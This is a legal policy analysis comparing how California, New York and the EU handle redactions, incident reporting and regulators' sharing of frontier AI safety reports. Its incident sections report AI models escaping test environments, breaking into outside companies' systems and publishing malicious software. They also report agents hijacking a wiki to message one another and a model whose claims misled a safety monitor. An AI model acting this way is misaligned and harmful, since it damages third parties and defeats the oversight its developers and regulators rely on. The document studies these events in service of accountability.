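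The Code also limits how long a developer can delay publication by independent evaluators who test a model after its release. If the evaluators follow the developer's disclosure procedure and meet the Code's other conditions, the developer cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the systemic risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent provision.

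### One paragraph under three rules

Suppose that the company's internal report on the biology experiment contains this paragraph:

> An outside laboratory ran the test for us. Thirty people without biology training used the model to plan how to produce a pathogen, and thirty used a search engine. The model group averaged 61 points out of 100 and the search group 34, which puts the model above our danger threshold. The largest gain came from one laboratory step that the model explained. Some participants got past our filter by disguising their requests in a particular way. We prepared the model for the test with our own training method. The laboratory scored one step against classified data from a US agency.

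The table shows what a large developer could do with each detail.

| Detail | Transparency report (California, New York) | Public summary (EU Code) | Model Report (EU Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better plans with the model; threshold crossed | Must publish | Must publish in general terms, if a summary is necessary | Must include |
| Group sizes and exact scores | May leave out of the summary, but has no obvious ground for a redaction | May leave out | Must include |
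| The laboratory step | May redact for public safety | May leave out | Must include if it matters to understanding the risk |
| The way past the filter | May redact for public safety or cybersecurity | May remove to protect safeguards | Must include as a limitation of the safeguards |
| The training method | May redact if it is a trade secret | May remove as commercially sensitive | Must include |
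| The classified data | May redact for national security or to comply with federal law | May leave out | May redact if US national security law requires it |
| The laboratory's role | Must publish the extent of its involvement | May leave out | Must include, though an existing agreement may keep the laboratory's own report out |

For California, the company could publish two sentences giving the main result, the threshold crossed and the laboratory's role. This version would need no explanation because it would have no redactions. If the company published the whole paragraph, it could black out the laboratory step, how to bypass the filter, the training method and the classified data, giving a reason for each.

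Neither act sets a minimum that developers must leave unredacted. In principle, a company could try to redact its main result by arguing that it would attract people who want to build weapons. But it would be hard to convince a court that public safety requires hiding the kind of conclusion that competitors routinely publish. OpenAI published a "High" biological rating for GPT-6 Astra. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic openly treats several models as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training.

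### Redactions in documents published in 2026

Anthropic's risk reports contain some of the clearest recent examples of redactions. The company publishes these reports under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and addresses SB 53 in separate documents, so the act's rules on explaining redactions may not apply to the risk reports.

Anthropic redacted an entire appendix from the February report. The title reads only "[Appendix redacted]", and a footnote cites "public safety considerations". The company gave the same reason for cutting part of a passage on its rule that a second employee must approve access to model weights. The appendix footnote doesn't describe the character of the missing material, so it would satisfy SB 53 only if naming the subject would itself be dangerous. The rest of the security section is fairly open. It lists ten controls that protect the weights, and in it Anthropic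 says it does not claim to be able to stop state-backed attackers with novel techniques.

Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, the unredacted version of another of its reports, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of organisations that use it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counts five redactions, four labelled as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR considered how broad the redactions were, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with the report.

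METR thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although it thought the company could have released some of the information in one of them. It also found that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none and was only commercially sensitive. In a document published to comply with SB 53, that distinction could determine whether the redaction was lawful.

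The same review shows that a developer can leave out a finding without redacting anything. Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task unnoticed, had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 probably performs worse on the test than reported. Anthropic had left this out of its report, with no footnote to mark the omission. METR did not assess whether such omissions were appropriate, but it made the finding public by mentioning it in its review. The finding would have made the model look less dangerous, so Anthropic had no obvious motive to hide it.

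In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse, as well as commercially sensitive text where the public benefit did not justify publication. This standard is looser than SB 53's in that it covers commercial information that is not a trade secret. But it is also stricter, because Anthropic weighs its commercial interest against the public's, while SB 53 lets developers withhold trade secrets however useful they would be to the public.

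The most disputed redaction came in August, when Anthropic removed an entire incident from its next risk report. Before publication, the company had its model Claude Mythos 5 compare the draft with internal documents and messages. The model wrote in its review that the incident was among the most informative about alignment, or whether Anthropic's models behave as the company intends, and that the company could have described it in general terms. Anthropic published this criticism and called the review's criticisms fair but kept the redaction, The Next Web reports. Outsiders cannot check the model's assessment without details of the incident.

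### Whether the grounds are too wide

The main objection to the state rules is that the developer alone decides which redactions are necessary. "Public safety" can cover a recipe for a pathogen or a failure that makes the company look careless, and a reader who sees a one-line footnote cannot tell which was removed. METR could correct a wrong label only because Anthropic had chosen to show it the full text. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by how much the company had disclosed in August, assuming it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". According to Webull, Anthropic's updated policy requires it to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, but the policy is voluntary and the company can change it.

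Outsiders can use fairly general disclosures. MCNAIR noted that, to its knowledge, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test of whether a model can help with advanced biological weapons since the system card of 28 May, and urged the company to develop more. It needed no dangerous protocols to make that criticism. Examples like this support requiring companies to publish what they tested and what they concluded, but they do not show that the public needs the model's answers.

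The case for withholding those answers is strong. A developer can add to a cautious summary later, but it cannot take back a workable method for evading DNA screening once it is published. Malicious readers are a real concern. Anthropic has published case studies of scientific researchers who used its models to develop biological weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. Even Mowshowitz declined to explain publicly one of his worries about engineered misalignment, the deliberate corruption of a model's goals. Some developers might also record fewer weaknesses if they had to publish every one they found.

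METR's review is the best evidence that redaction can work as intended, since the redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. But it covers a single report from a company that volunteered for scrutiny, so it is weak evidence of what a less willing developer would redact. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*, a post on an earlier exercise of this kind, praises the arrangement as a way to publish risk reports without leaking sensitive information. That arrangement relies on an outsider reading the unredacted report, which neither California nor New York requires.

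Anthropic and members of Congress have also disagreed over what a developer may withhold. In August, members asked the company to publish its logs of incidents in which its models had entered other companies' systems during tests, in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). In a follow-up, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered questions about the models' prompts and reasoning. Anthropic has meanwhile agreed to give METR the transcripts and to let employees share confidential information with METR.

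The state acts' grounds for redaction seem broadly reasonable, but the acts don't require developers to show anyone outside the company what they redact. New York's 2025 text included a remedy, and the state's new office might be able to restore something like it through rulemaking. California would probably need to amend its act.

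## How incidents must be reported

California, New York and the EU require incident reports to officials, usually within days, so redaction matters less than it does for public documents. Their definitions of a reportable incident differ, and some of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 fell into the gaps between them. China also requires incident reports. In July 2025, it and the EU were the only jurisdictions that did so for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

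### Two definitions

Under California's SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

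New York's RAISE Act has the same four. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that Illinois has adopted them too.

These thresholds are high, and only the fourth event can occur without any harm. If someone stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt, no matter how dangerous the model was. The second event presumably requires casualties or property damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk.

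SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition of an incident, which also covers theft of weights that damages property. This definition helps determine which employees the act protects, but it does not change what the developer must report.

The AI Act's "serious incident" starts much lower. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these harms:

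- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

If a chatbot gave a user bad advice about medication and the user ended up in intensive care, the provider of the underlying model would probably have to report it in the EU. California would not require a report, because no weights were stolen, the developer did not lose control of the model, and harm to one patient is far short of a catastrophe.

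However, the European definition is narrower in that it always requires harm. If a model hides its actions from its developer without causing harm, the event could be a critical safety incident in California but only a "near miss" in Europe, the Code of Practice's term for a serious incident that could have happened but did not. A near miss has no reporting deadline of its own.

It is less clear whether signatories to the Code must report every serious cyberattack. The Act's list of harms does not mention cyberattacks, but the Code sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, even by the model itself. The Code also provides that the Act's definitions prevail over other interpretations, so a signatory could argue that it need not report a breach that caused none of the harms on the Act's list. However, the Code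 lists breaches separately and says its commitments should be read in light of their purpose. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) does not settle the point, because it covers high-risk AI systems but not the separate duty for general-purpose models.

### Deadlines

| | Event | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
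| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| California and New York | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
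| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same |

The 24-hour warning goes to the appropriate authority for the emergency, such as the police. It is required only if the event is already a critical safety incident, so imminent danger alone is not enough.

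A developer in California could argue that it "discovers" an incident only when its investigation has confirmed every element of the definition, which might take months if the question is whether a model was deceptive. That argument is much harder to make in New York, where a reasonable belief is enough. Under the Code, the reporting period starts when a signatory learns that its model was involved, and the signatory has to report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm.

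None of these deadlines is counted from when the incident happens, so a developer that monitors its models poorly may not face one for a long time. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes such a case. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the roughly 18,000 posts they left.

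To reduce this problem, the Code has signatories look for incidents in media and police reports, social media and research papers, and make it easier for users and other companies to report them. In California and New York, members of the public can report a critical safety incident directly to the state, but officials have to review only developers' reports.

The required contents of a report also differ between jurisdictions, as the deadlines do. A report in California or New York must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to. A company could therefore comply with half a page and never tell the state what caused the incident.

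Under the Code, the initial report covers the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the developer's response, and any recommendations for the authorities. The developer updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By then it must supply a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed. An incident counts as resolved when the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks.

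Developers that have not signed the Code have no fixed deadlines, but the AI Act requires them to report "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The Claude incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic searched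 141,006 test runs and had identified all three incidents by 24 July.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached before publishing had not noticed anything. In the most damaging incident, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January, and disclosed it on 9 September.

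No authority appears to have ruled on whether Anthropic had to report any of this. Based on the published facts, California probably did not require a report. No one gained access to model weights, Anthropic reported no injuries, and the known damage is far below $1 billion. Even if the company lost control of its models, SB 53 would require it to report that only if someone was hurt.

The remaining possible ground for reporting is deception of the developer. Anthropic found that the models had not tried to conceal what they did or to evade oversight, which is a strong argument against a duty to report. But some of the evidence in Anthropic's September assessment complicates that argument. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic later ran a new monitor over that reasoning, the model's claims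 led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Tests of the model's internal workings weakly suggested that it was less sure than its statements implied. SB 53 does not specify whether a model uses "deceptive techniques" when it misleads a monitor by stating something it partly believes.

The exception for evaluations might not help Anthropic, since it designed the tests to elicit hacking, not deception. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. They think materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to prove in that case, and the same is true here. Anthropic called its incidents serious and more severe than anything it had reported before, but it found that the models never pursued goals beyond the exercise.

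If a report was due in California, the obvious deadline was 8 August, 15 days after Anthropic identified the first three incidents. The company could say that any deception became apparent only during the later assessment, but even then the deadline would have been 24 September at the latest.

California said the OpenAI breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In one respect the case for reporting it was stronger than for the Claude incident, because OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of their test environment, while Claude used a connection that was already open. Although California did not consider the breach reportable, it sued OpenAI over it in November, calling it "entirely foreseeable" and alleging that the company had misled the public about how unsafe its products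 are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

New York's reporting duties had not yet taken effect. If they had, and if the incidents had qualified, Anthropic would have had to report them by 27 July, the same day it notified its testing partner and the affected organisations.

A report to the AI Office is much easier to justify. Anthropic signed the Code, and a model that breaks into a company's systems has carried out a cyberattack in the ordinary sense. The initial report would have been due by 29 July, five days after 24 July. Anthropic seems to have told the Commission at about that time. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said whether Anthropic's message arrived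 by 29 July or contained what the Code requires.

Anthropic could still argue that no report was due. A few hundred rows of data and some stolen credentials may not amount to a "serious" breach, although they might if the data were personal. The Act's duty also applies once a provider places a model on the market, and Anthropic could point out that it runs these tests before release and that one of the models was purely for internal research. The Code weakens this second argument, because signatories agree to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and Anthropic had released some of the models by the time it found the incidents.

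Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that legal opinion is divided on the Act's reach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the OpenAI breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent both companies requests for information in October, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, but they do not establish that either company reported late.

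If the Code applied, Anthropic also owed updates, the first by 26 August if it had filed on 29 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new safeguards on 31 August. If those safeguards resolved the incidents, the final report was due by 30 October. The fourth incident probably needed its own report within five days of its discovery in August. The Code lets a signatory combine similar incidents that occurred in the same reporting period, but this one had occurred seven months earlier.

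On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Neither the state acts nor the Code requires an outside evaluator to file a report. Any reporting deadline for Anthropic would have run from the day the company learned of the incident.

### Whether the states ask for too little

Arnold and Llerena argue that the state definitions require an event to meet the test of pointing to a greater risk of catastrophe before the developer has to report it, even though officials often need the developer's information to judge whether it meets that test. They would base the duty on unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures, whether or not anyone came to harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation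 from California* that OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

A wider reporting duty could discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to search its records, and a company that expected each discovery to bring a filing and an investigation might search less thoroughly. A small state office could also struggle to handle hundreds of minor reports. To address these concerns, Arnold and Llerena propose minimum standards for risk assessments, longer deadlines for less urgent events, and confidentiality for sensitive reports. A state report contains only four short items, so the burden of writing one is a weak reason for setting the threshold so high. The burden would be a better reason to reserve detailed reports, like those in the Code, for the worst incidents.

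The EU has a smaller version of the same gap, as The Next Web points out that the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting misbehaviour without consequences. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's agents caused measurable harm on the German wiki. OpenAI still filed a report, and the Commission confirmed receiving it but would not say when it arrived.

### Annual reports

Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so most people will learn about them only from an annual summary. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce one each year from 1 January 2027, with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's new office must do the same from 1 January 2028. Both offices must leave out sensitive material, on the same grounds that allow developers to redact their own documents. Each office sends its summary to the state's governor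 and legislators. The acts do not expressly require publication, though reports of this kind usually become public.

Summaries will be difficult to anonymise because there are so few frontier developers. If a summary mentioned a cybersecurity test in which models entered the systems of three outside organisations, any reader who followed the news would know that the developer was Anthropic. Officials may have to include such an event only in a count of incidents.

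California's first summary may not mention the Claude incidents, because it covers critical safety incidents and these probably did not qualify. New York's office must also include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could discuss an event that no developer had to report. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must send a similar summary of employees' reports to the Legislature and the governor, but the act does not require the office to publish it.

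### Federal standards

A developer may eventually be able to satisfy both states by following a federal reporting standard. Each state's office would first have to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and has reporting requirements at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would create such a law, but federal agency guidance could be enough.

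The developer would then declare that it intended to follow the federal standard. If it broke that standard, it would also violate the state act. New York would also require it to send the state a copy of each report when it sent the original to the federal authorities. California has no such rule, and a federal standard can qualify there even if it requires no reports to the state. California could therefore designate a standard and stop receiving the reports it needs for its annual summary.

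Neither state can designate the EU's Code, however strict its deadlines, because each can designate only federal documents. The acts contain no explanation for this limit, but two reasons are plausible. Congress can override state law, so the states had good reason to provide for a federal system in advance. A state that accepted the Code would also have to decide whether a company had complied with European rules, which the Commission interprets and can change. Until California amends SB 53, a company that has given the AI Office a full account of an incident within five days must still file separately in California if the event meets the act's definition.

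## When regulators may release or share what they hold

Government offices hold a growing number of reports on frontier models. Officials seldom have to release these reports, but they have more freedom to release them or share them with other authorities than the word "confidential" suggests.

### Article 78 of the AI Act

The basic European rule is the EU AI Act's *Article 78*. It binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act, and it covers the information they obtain in that work. They must respect its confidentiality in a way that protects, in particular:

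- intellectual property, trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code
- the effective implementation of the act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

The protection for trade secrets has an exception for cases such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. The exception comes from the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, which mainly concerns lawsuits over stolen secrets, so it is unclear how far an official could rely on it.

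Article 78 does not forbid every release. The mere fact that a model crossed a danger threshold is probably not a trade secret, and publishing it might not damage any of the interests the article lists. The company could argue that the fact is confidential business information, a broader category than trade secrets. The AI Office also has a practical reason not to publish, since it relies on companies to report candidly.

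Article 78 leaves intact any powers that authorities already have to exchange information and issue warnings. If the AI Office learned that a method of bypassing one model's filters was spreading, the article would not stop it from alerting national authorities under those powers. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The public can therefore learn that the AI Office supervises a model, but not what the Office's file on that model contains.

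Authorities must also delete data once they no longer need it. If the AI Office deletes a finding it never released, the company could hold the only remaining copy.

### Requests for documents

Any EU citizen or resident can ask the Commission for a document under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents. The right also covers documents the Commission received from companies, so a journalist could ask for a Model Report. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply.

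The Commission would very probably withhold most of the report. It must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, however strong the public's interest in seeing the report. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies release. When only parts of a document are sensitive, the Commission has to release the rest.

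Article 78 does not obviously displace this right, because authorities must protect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", and the 2001 regulation is part of Union law. It is harder to say how closely the Commission must read a document before refusing to release it. In cartel and merger cases, the EU courts allow the Commission to presume that releasing documents from its file would do harm. But in *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* in 2020, the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical study report with limited redactions, because the company had not explained specifically how releasing the remaining passages would harm it.

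A Model Report resembles both kinds of document. A company submits it as part of routine supervision, as it would a study of a medicine, but the AI Office may later use it in an investigation. If the courts followed the medicines case, the AI Office would have to decide passage by passage what to release, and might have to disclose the main result of the biology experiment while withholding the method. Someone who is refused a document can ask the Commission to reconsider and then go to the EU's General Court, which can take years.

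### Foreign regulators

Article 78(5) allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU when the exchange is necessary and complies with any relevant international or trade agreements. The two sides must already have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

A general promise to cooperate is not enough for the AI Office to share confidential findings with another country. In November 2024, for example, the Commission and Singapore signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety, but the AI Office could send Singapore a confidential finding only if that arrangement, or a further agreement, contained the necessary guarantees. The recipient must also be a "regulatory authority". The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but does not regulate companies, so the AI Office might have trouble sharing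 a Model Report with it even under a confidentiality arrangement.

### The AI Office's own tests

The AI Office can also produce findings itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out procedures for examining general-purpose models and for conducting proceedings that may end in a fine.

To examine a model, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the access it wants and the deadline. The regulation lets it ask for more than the customer interface, including the source code, the model's weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. Officials can ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees, if it is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the work.

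The Commission can also require a company to disable any logging that could record what the evaluators do, "to the extent necessary to ensure the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation process". Companies routinely keep such logs, and a developer that could read the evaluators' questions might work out which danger worried them and train the model to give safer answers before the evaluation ended. With logging off, the developer may not know what the AI Office has found until officials choose to share it.

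The Commission can appoint independent experts to conduct these evaluations. When it assesses their independence, it considers any contracts they had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Article 78 and the EU treaties' rule on professional secrecy require the experts to keep what they learn confidential. An academic who tests a model for the AI Office therefore has much less freedom to publish the results than one who tests it independently.

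### Contested information

The regulation's disclosure rules are more detailed once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. Suppose the Commission accuses a developer of understating a biological risk and relies partly on a rival company's documents. The developer has a right to defend itself, but the rival wants to protect its secrets.

After the Commission notifies the developer of its preliminary findings, the developer can ask for access to the file. It receives every document mentioned in those findings, with the rival's secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually see the whole file unredacted, except for internal documents of the Commission and other authorities. The developer must name these people in advance, and they cannot be its employees. They must not share what they read with anyone, including the developer. In exceptional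 cases, the Commission can withhold a document from them too.

Article 9 of the regulation covers disputes over what is confidential. The Commission can tell a company to identify its secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version with a short description of each redaction. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

The Commission can also reject a claim of confidentiality, either because the information is not really confidential or because there is an "overriding interest in its disclosure". It then follows these steps:

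1. The Commission tells the company that it intends to disclose the information.
2. The company has one week to object. If it does not, the Commission can go ahead.
3. If the company objects, the Commission can adopt a reasoned decision that sets a date for disclosure.
4. That date must be at least one week after the Commission notifies the company of the decision.

A disputed disclosure could therefore happen just over two weeks after the first notice. The company's best chance of stopping it would be to ask the General Court for an urgent suspension during the second week.

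The regulation does not define an "overriding interest". The phrase is wide enough to include the public's interest in knowing about a danger, but the recitals mention only an accused company's need to defend itself. Article 9 also seems to cover only the files of these proceedings, so the AI Office would find it hard to use the procedure to publish a Model Report it received through ordinary supervision. A fining decision is a more likely route to publication. The Commission can ask companies to mark the secrets in a decision, which suggests it expects to release redacted versions.

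### Two opposite complaints

In *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025), Gauci argued that Article 78 shields companies too much because they can claim trade secrecy with little evidence, while a regulator must show that disclosure is "strictly necessary". In Gauci's view, authorities therefore struggle to obtain material before they can use it. Gauci called for secure facilities where experts could examine algorithms, and for a 30-day deadline for companies to justify secrecy claims.

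Article 78 does not support the main part of this criticism. Its "strictly necessary" test limits what authorities may request, not what they may disclose, and the article gives companies no right to refuse a request because the answer contains a trade secret. Gauci also quotes a clause that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but that clause does not appear in Article 78. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access to a model, and the 2026 regulation supplies some of the procedures that Gauci wanted. It requires companies to justify secrecy and lets outside experts read sensitive documents under strict conditions. However, these procedures do not apply to the national authorities that supervise most other AI systems, and Gauci's article was largely about those authorities.

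Gauci relies heavily on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the Court of Justice held in February 2025 that a company cannot refuse to explain an automated credit decision just by claiming a trade secret. An authority or court has to weigh the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. The case concerned a person's right to information about a decision on her own credit, so it offers little support to a member of the public who wants to read a Model Report. The complaint still has some force for Model Reports, because Article 78 contains no test for when the public's interest in a finding outweighs a company's interest in secrecy.

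CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, made the opposite complaint about a draft of the regulation. In its April submission, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), it objected that access to the file was too broad and could expose source code and other valuable secrets. It wanted a need-to-know test for third parties and more than one week to object to a disclosure. It also opposed the power to disable logging, because companies use logs to detect intruders and the AI Act requires them to protect models with systemic risk.

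Some of the final rules meet these concerns better than others:

| CCIA Europe's concern | Final text |
|---|---|
| Only 14 days to answer preliminary findings | At least 21 days |
| One week to object to disclosure | Still one week |
| No logs of the Commission's access | The power remains, but only to the extent necessary |
| Outside experts may keep sensitive data | The duty to delete unneeded data applies to them |
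| Secrets may reach competitors through the file | Only named outside advisers see unredacted documents, under a duty not to share them |

One week is short for a company that has to check hundreds of passages. The Commission can extend some deadlines on request, but it may not be able to extend this one, because the regulation itself sets it. An outside adviser who takes a job with a competitor within three years of the investigation's end has to inform the Commission and give assurances of continued secrecy, but the regulation does not forbid the move. CCIA Europe had reason to worry about this, because an expert who has studied how a rival trains its models cannot forget it.

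Its objection to file access is a much weaker argument against warning the public of a danger, because file access gives the public no information. Recipients can use the documents only for the proceedings and related cases.

### Public-records exemptions in the states

People can normally request government records in California and New York, but incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt. The California Legislature justified this by finding that releasing them "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident." California also exempts reports from employees who raise concerns. Early coverage of the RAISE Act, such as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), featured the New York exemption prominently.

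New York's exemption has a drafting problem. The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), exempts internal-use assessments made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one". But section 1421 deals with frameworks and transparency reports, and the duty to send those assessments to the state is in section 1422. New York probably copied California's clause and did not update the cross-reference when it moved the duty to another section. The reference works in California because the duty to send summaries of these assessments is in the same section as the publication duties.

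The state would have the stronger argument if a journalist claimed that the summaries are therefore not exempt, even though New York's courts read exemptions narrowly. Developers do not send the state any internal-use assessments under section 1421, so the journalist's reading would leave this part of the exemption covering almost nothing. The act also requires a confidential channel for the summaries and limits which officials can read them. Even if the journalist won, New York's general exemption for trade secrets could still protect much of the text. The legislature could remove the doubt by correcting one number.

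An exemption usually lets an agency withhold a record but does not forbid it to release the record. Neither act expressly bars officials from publishing an incident report, but both require the annual summaries to be anonymised, which suggests that the legislatures did not expect officials to name companies. Publishing an internal-use summary would be much harder to justify because of the limits on who can read it. In California, an agency that gives an exempt record to one member of the public generally loses the right to withhold it from others, so officials could not easily show a report only to a trusted researcher. The agency keeps that right if it shares the record with another agency that agrees to keep it confidential.

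The exemptions apply only to the government's records. A developer can publish its own incident report whenever it likes.

### Sharing by the states

Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may send an incident report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". When deciding whether to send it, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The act does not mention the EU's AI Office or any other foreign regulator. "State agencies" most naturally means California's own, so it is doubtful whether New York's office qualifies.

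Internal-use assessments are not on California's list of reports that officials can pass on. The act gives access only to "personnel with a specific need to know", which might include a state lawyer investigating the company but is very unlikely to include the whole Legislature.

New York's office can send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase the New York State Senate did not define or limit to the United States. The office may, but need not, consider the same kinds of risk as California. It must consider sending reports to the state's attorney general, who set up an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). If the attorney general sued a developer, details from a confidential report could appear in the public complaint.

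A report that New York's office sends to another government body remains exempt from disclosure, but only under New York's records law. A federal agency that received the report would apply the federal Freedom of Information Act, whose exemption for confidential business information would probably cover much of it. If a California agency received it, SB 53's exemption might not apply, because that exemption covers reports submitted to the Office of Emergency Services. To withhold the report, the agency might have to show that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighed the interest in disclosure.

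*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulation to share confidential reports between states. That could make the exchange secure, but each recipient would still need legal grounds to refuse a public request for the reports.

Read literally, the rules make it easier for New York to send a finding to the EU's AI Office than for the AI Office to send one to New York. New York's office could decide that the AI Office is a "governmental entity" and send it an internal-use summary about a model that is not on the European market, which the AI Office might otherwise never see. To send New York a Model Report, the AI Office would need a confidentiality arrangement, and a state office may not count as a regulatory authority of a third country. New York would also have to guarantee adequate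 protection, but the exemption in the RAISE Act covers developers' reports to the state, not documents from foreign regulators, so the state would have to rely on its general exemptions.

| | AI Office | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from the public | Can refuse on listed grounds but must release harmless parts | Incident reports and internal-use assessments exempt | Same, despite the faulty cross-reference |
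| Sharing incident reports at home | With national authorities | With the Legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | With other governmental entities |
| Sharing internal-use assessments at home | No duty on developers to submit them separately | No recipients named | With other governmental entities |
| Sharing abroad | With regulators under a confidentiality arrangement | No foreign recipients named | No express limit |

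### New York's power to require more

New York's office, DIGIT, has an unusual power to expand disclosure. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026), DIGIT "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would help safety and transparency. The section's examples are information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and copies of developers' frameworks.

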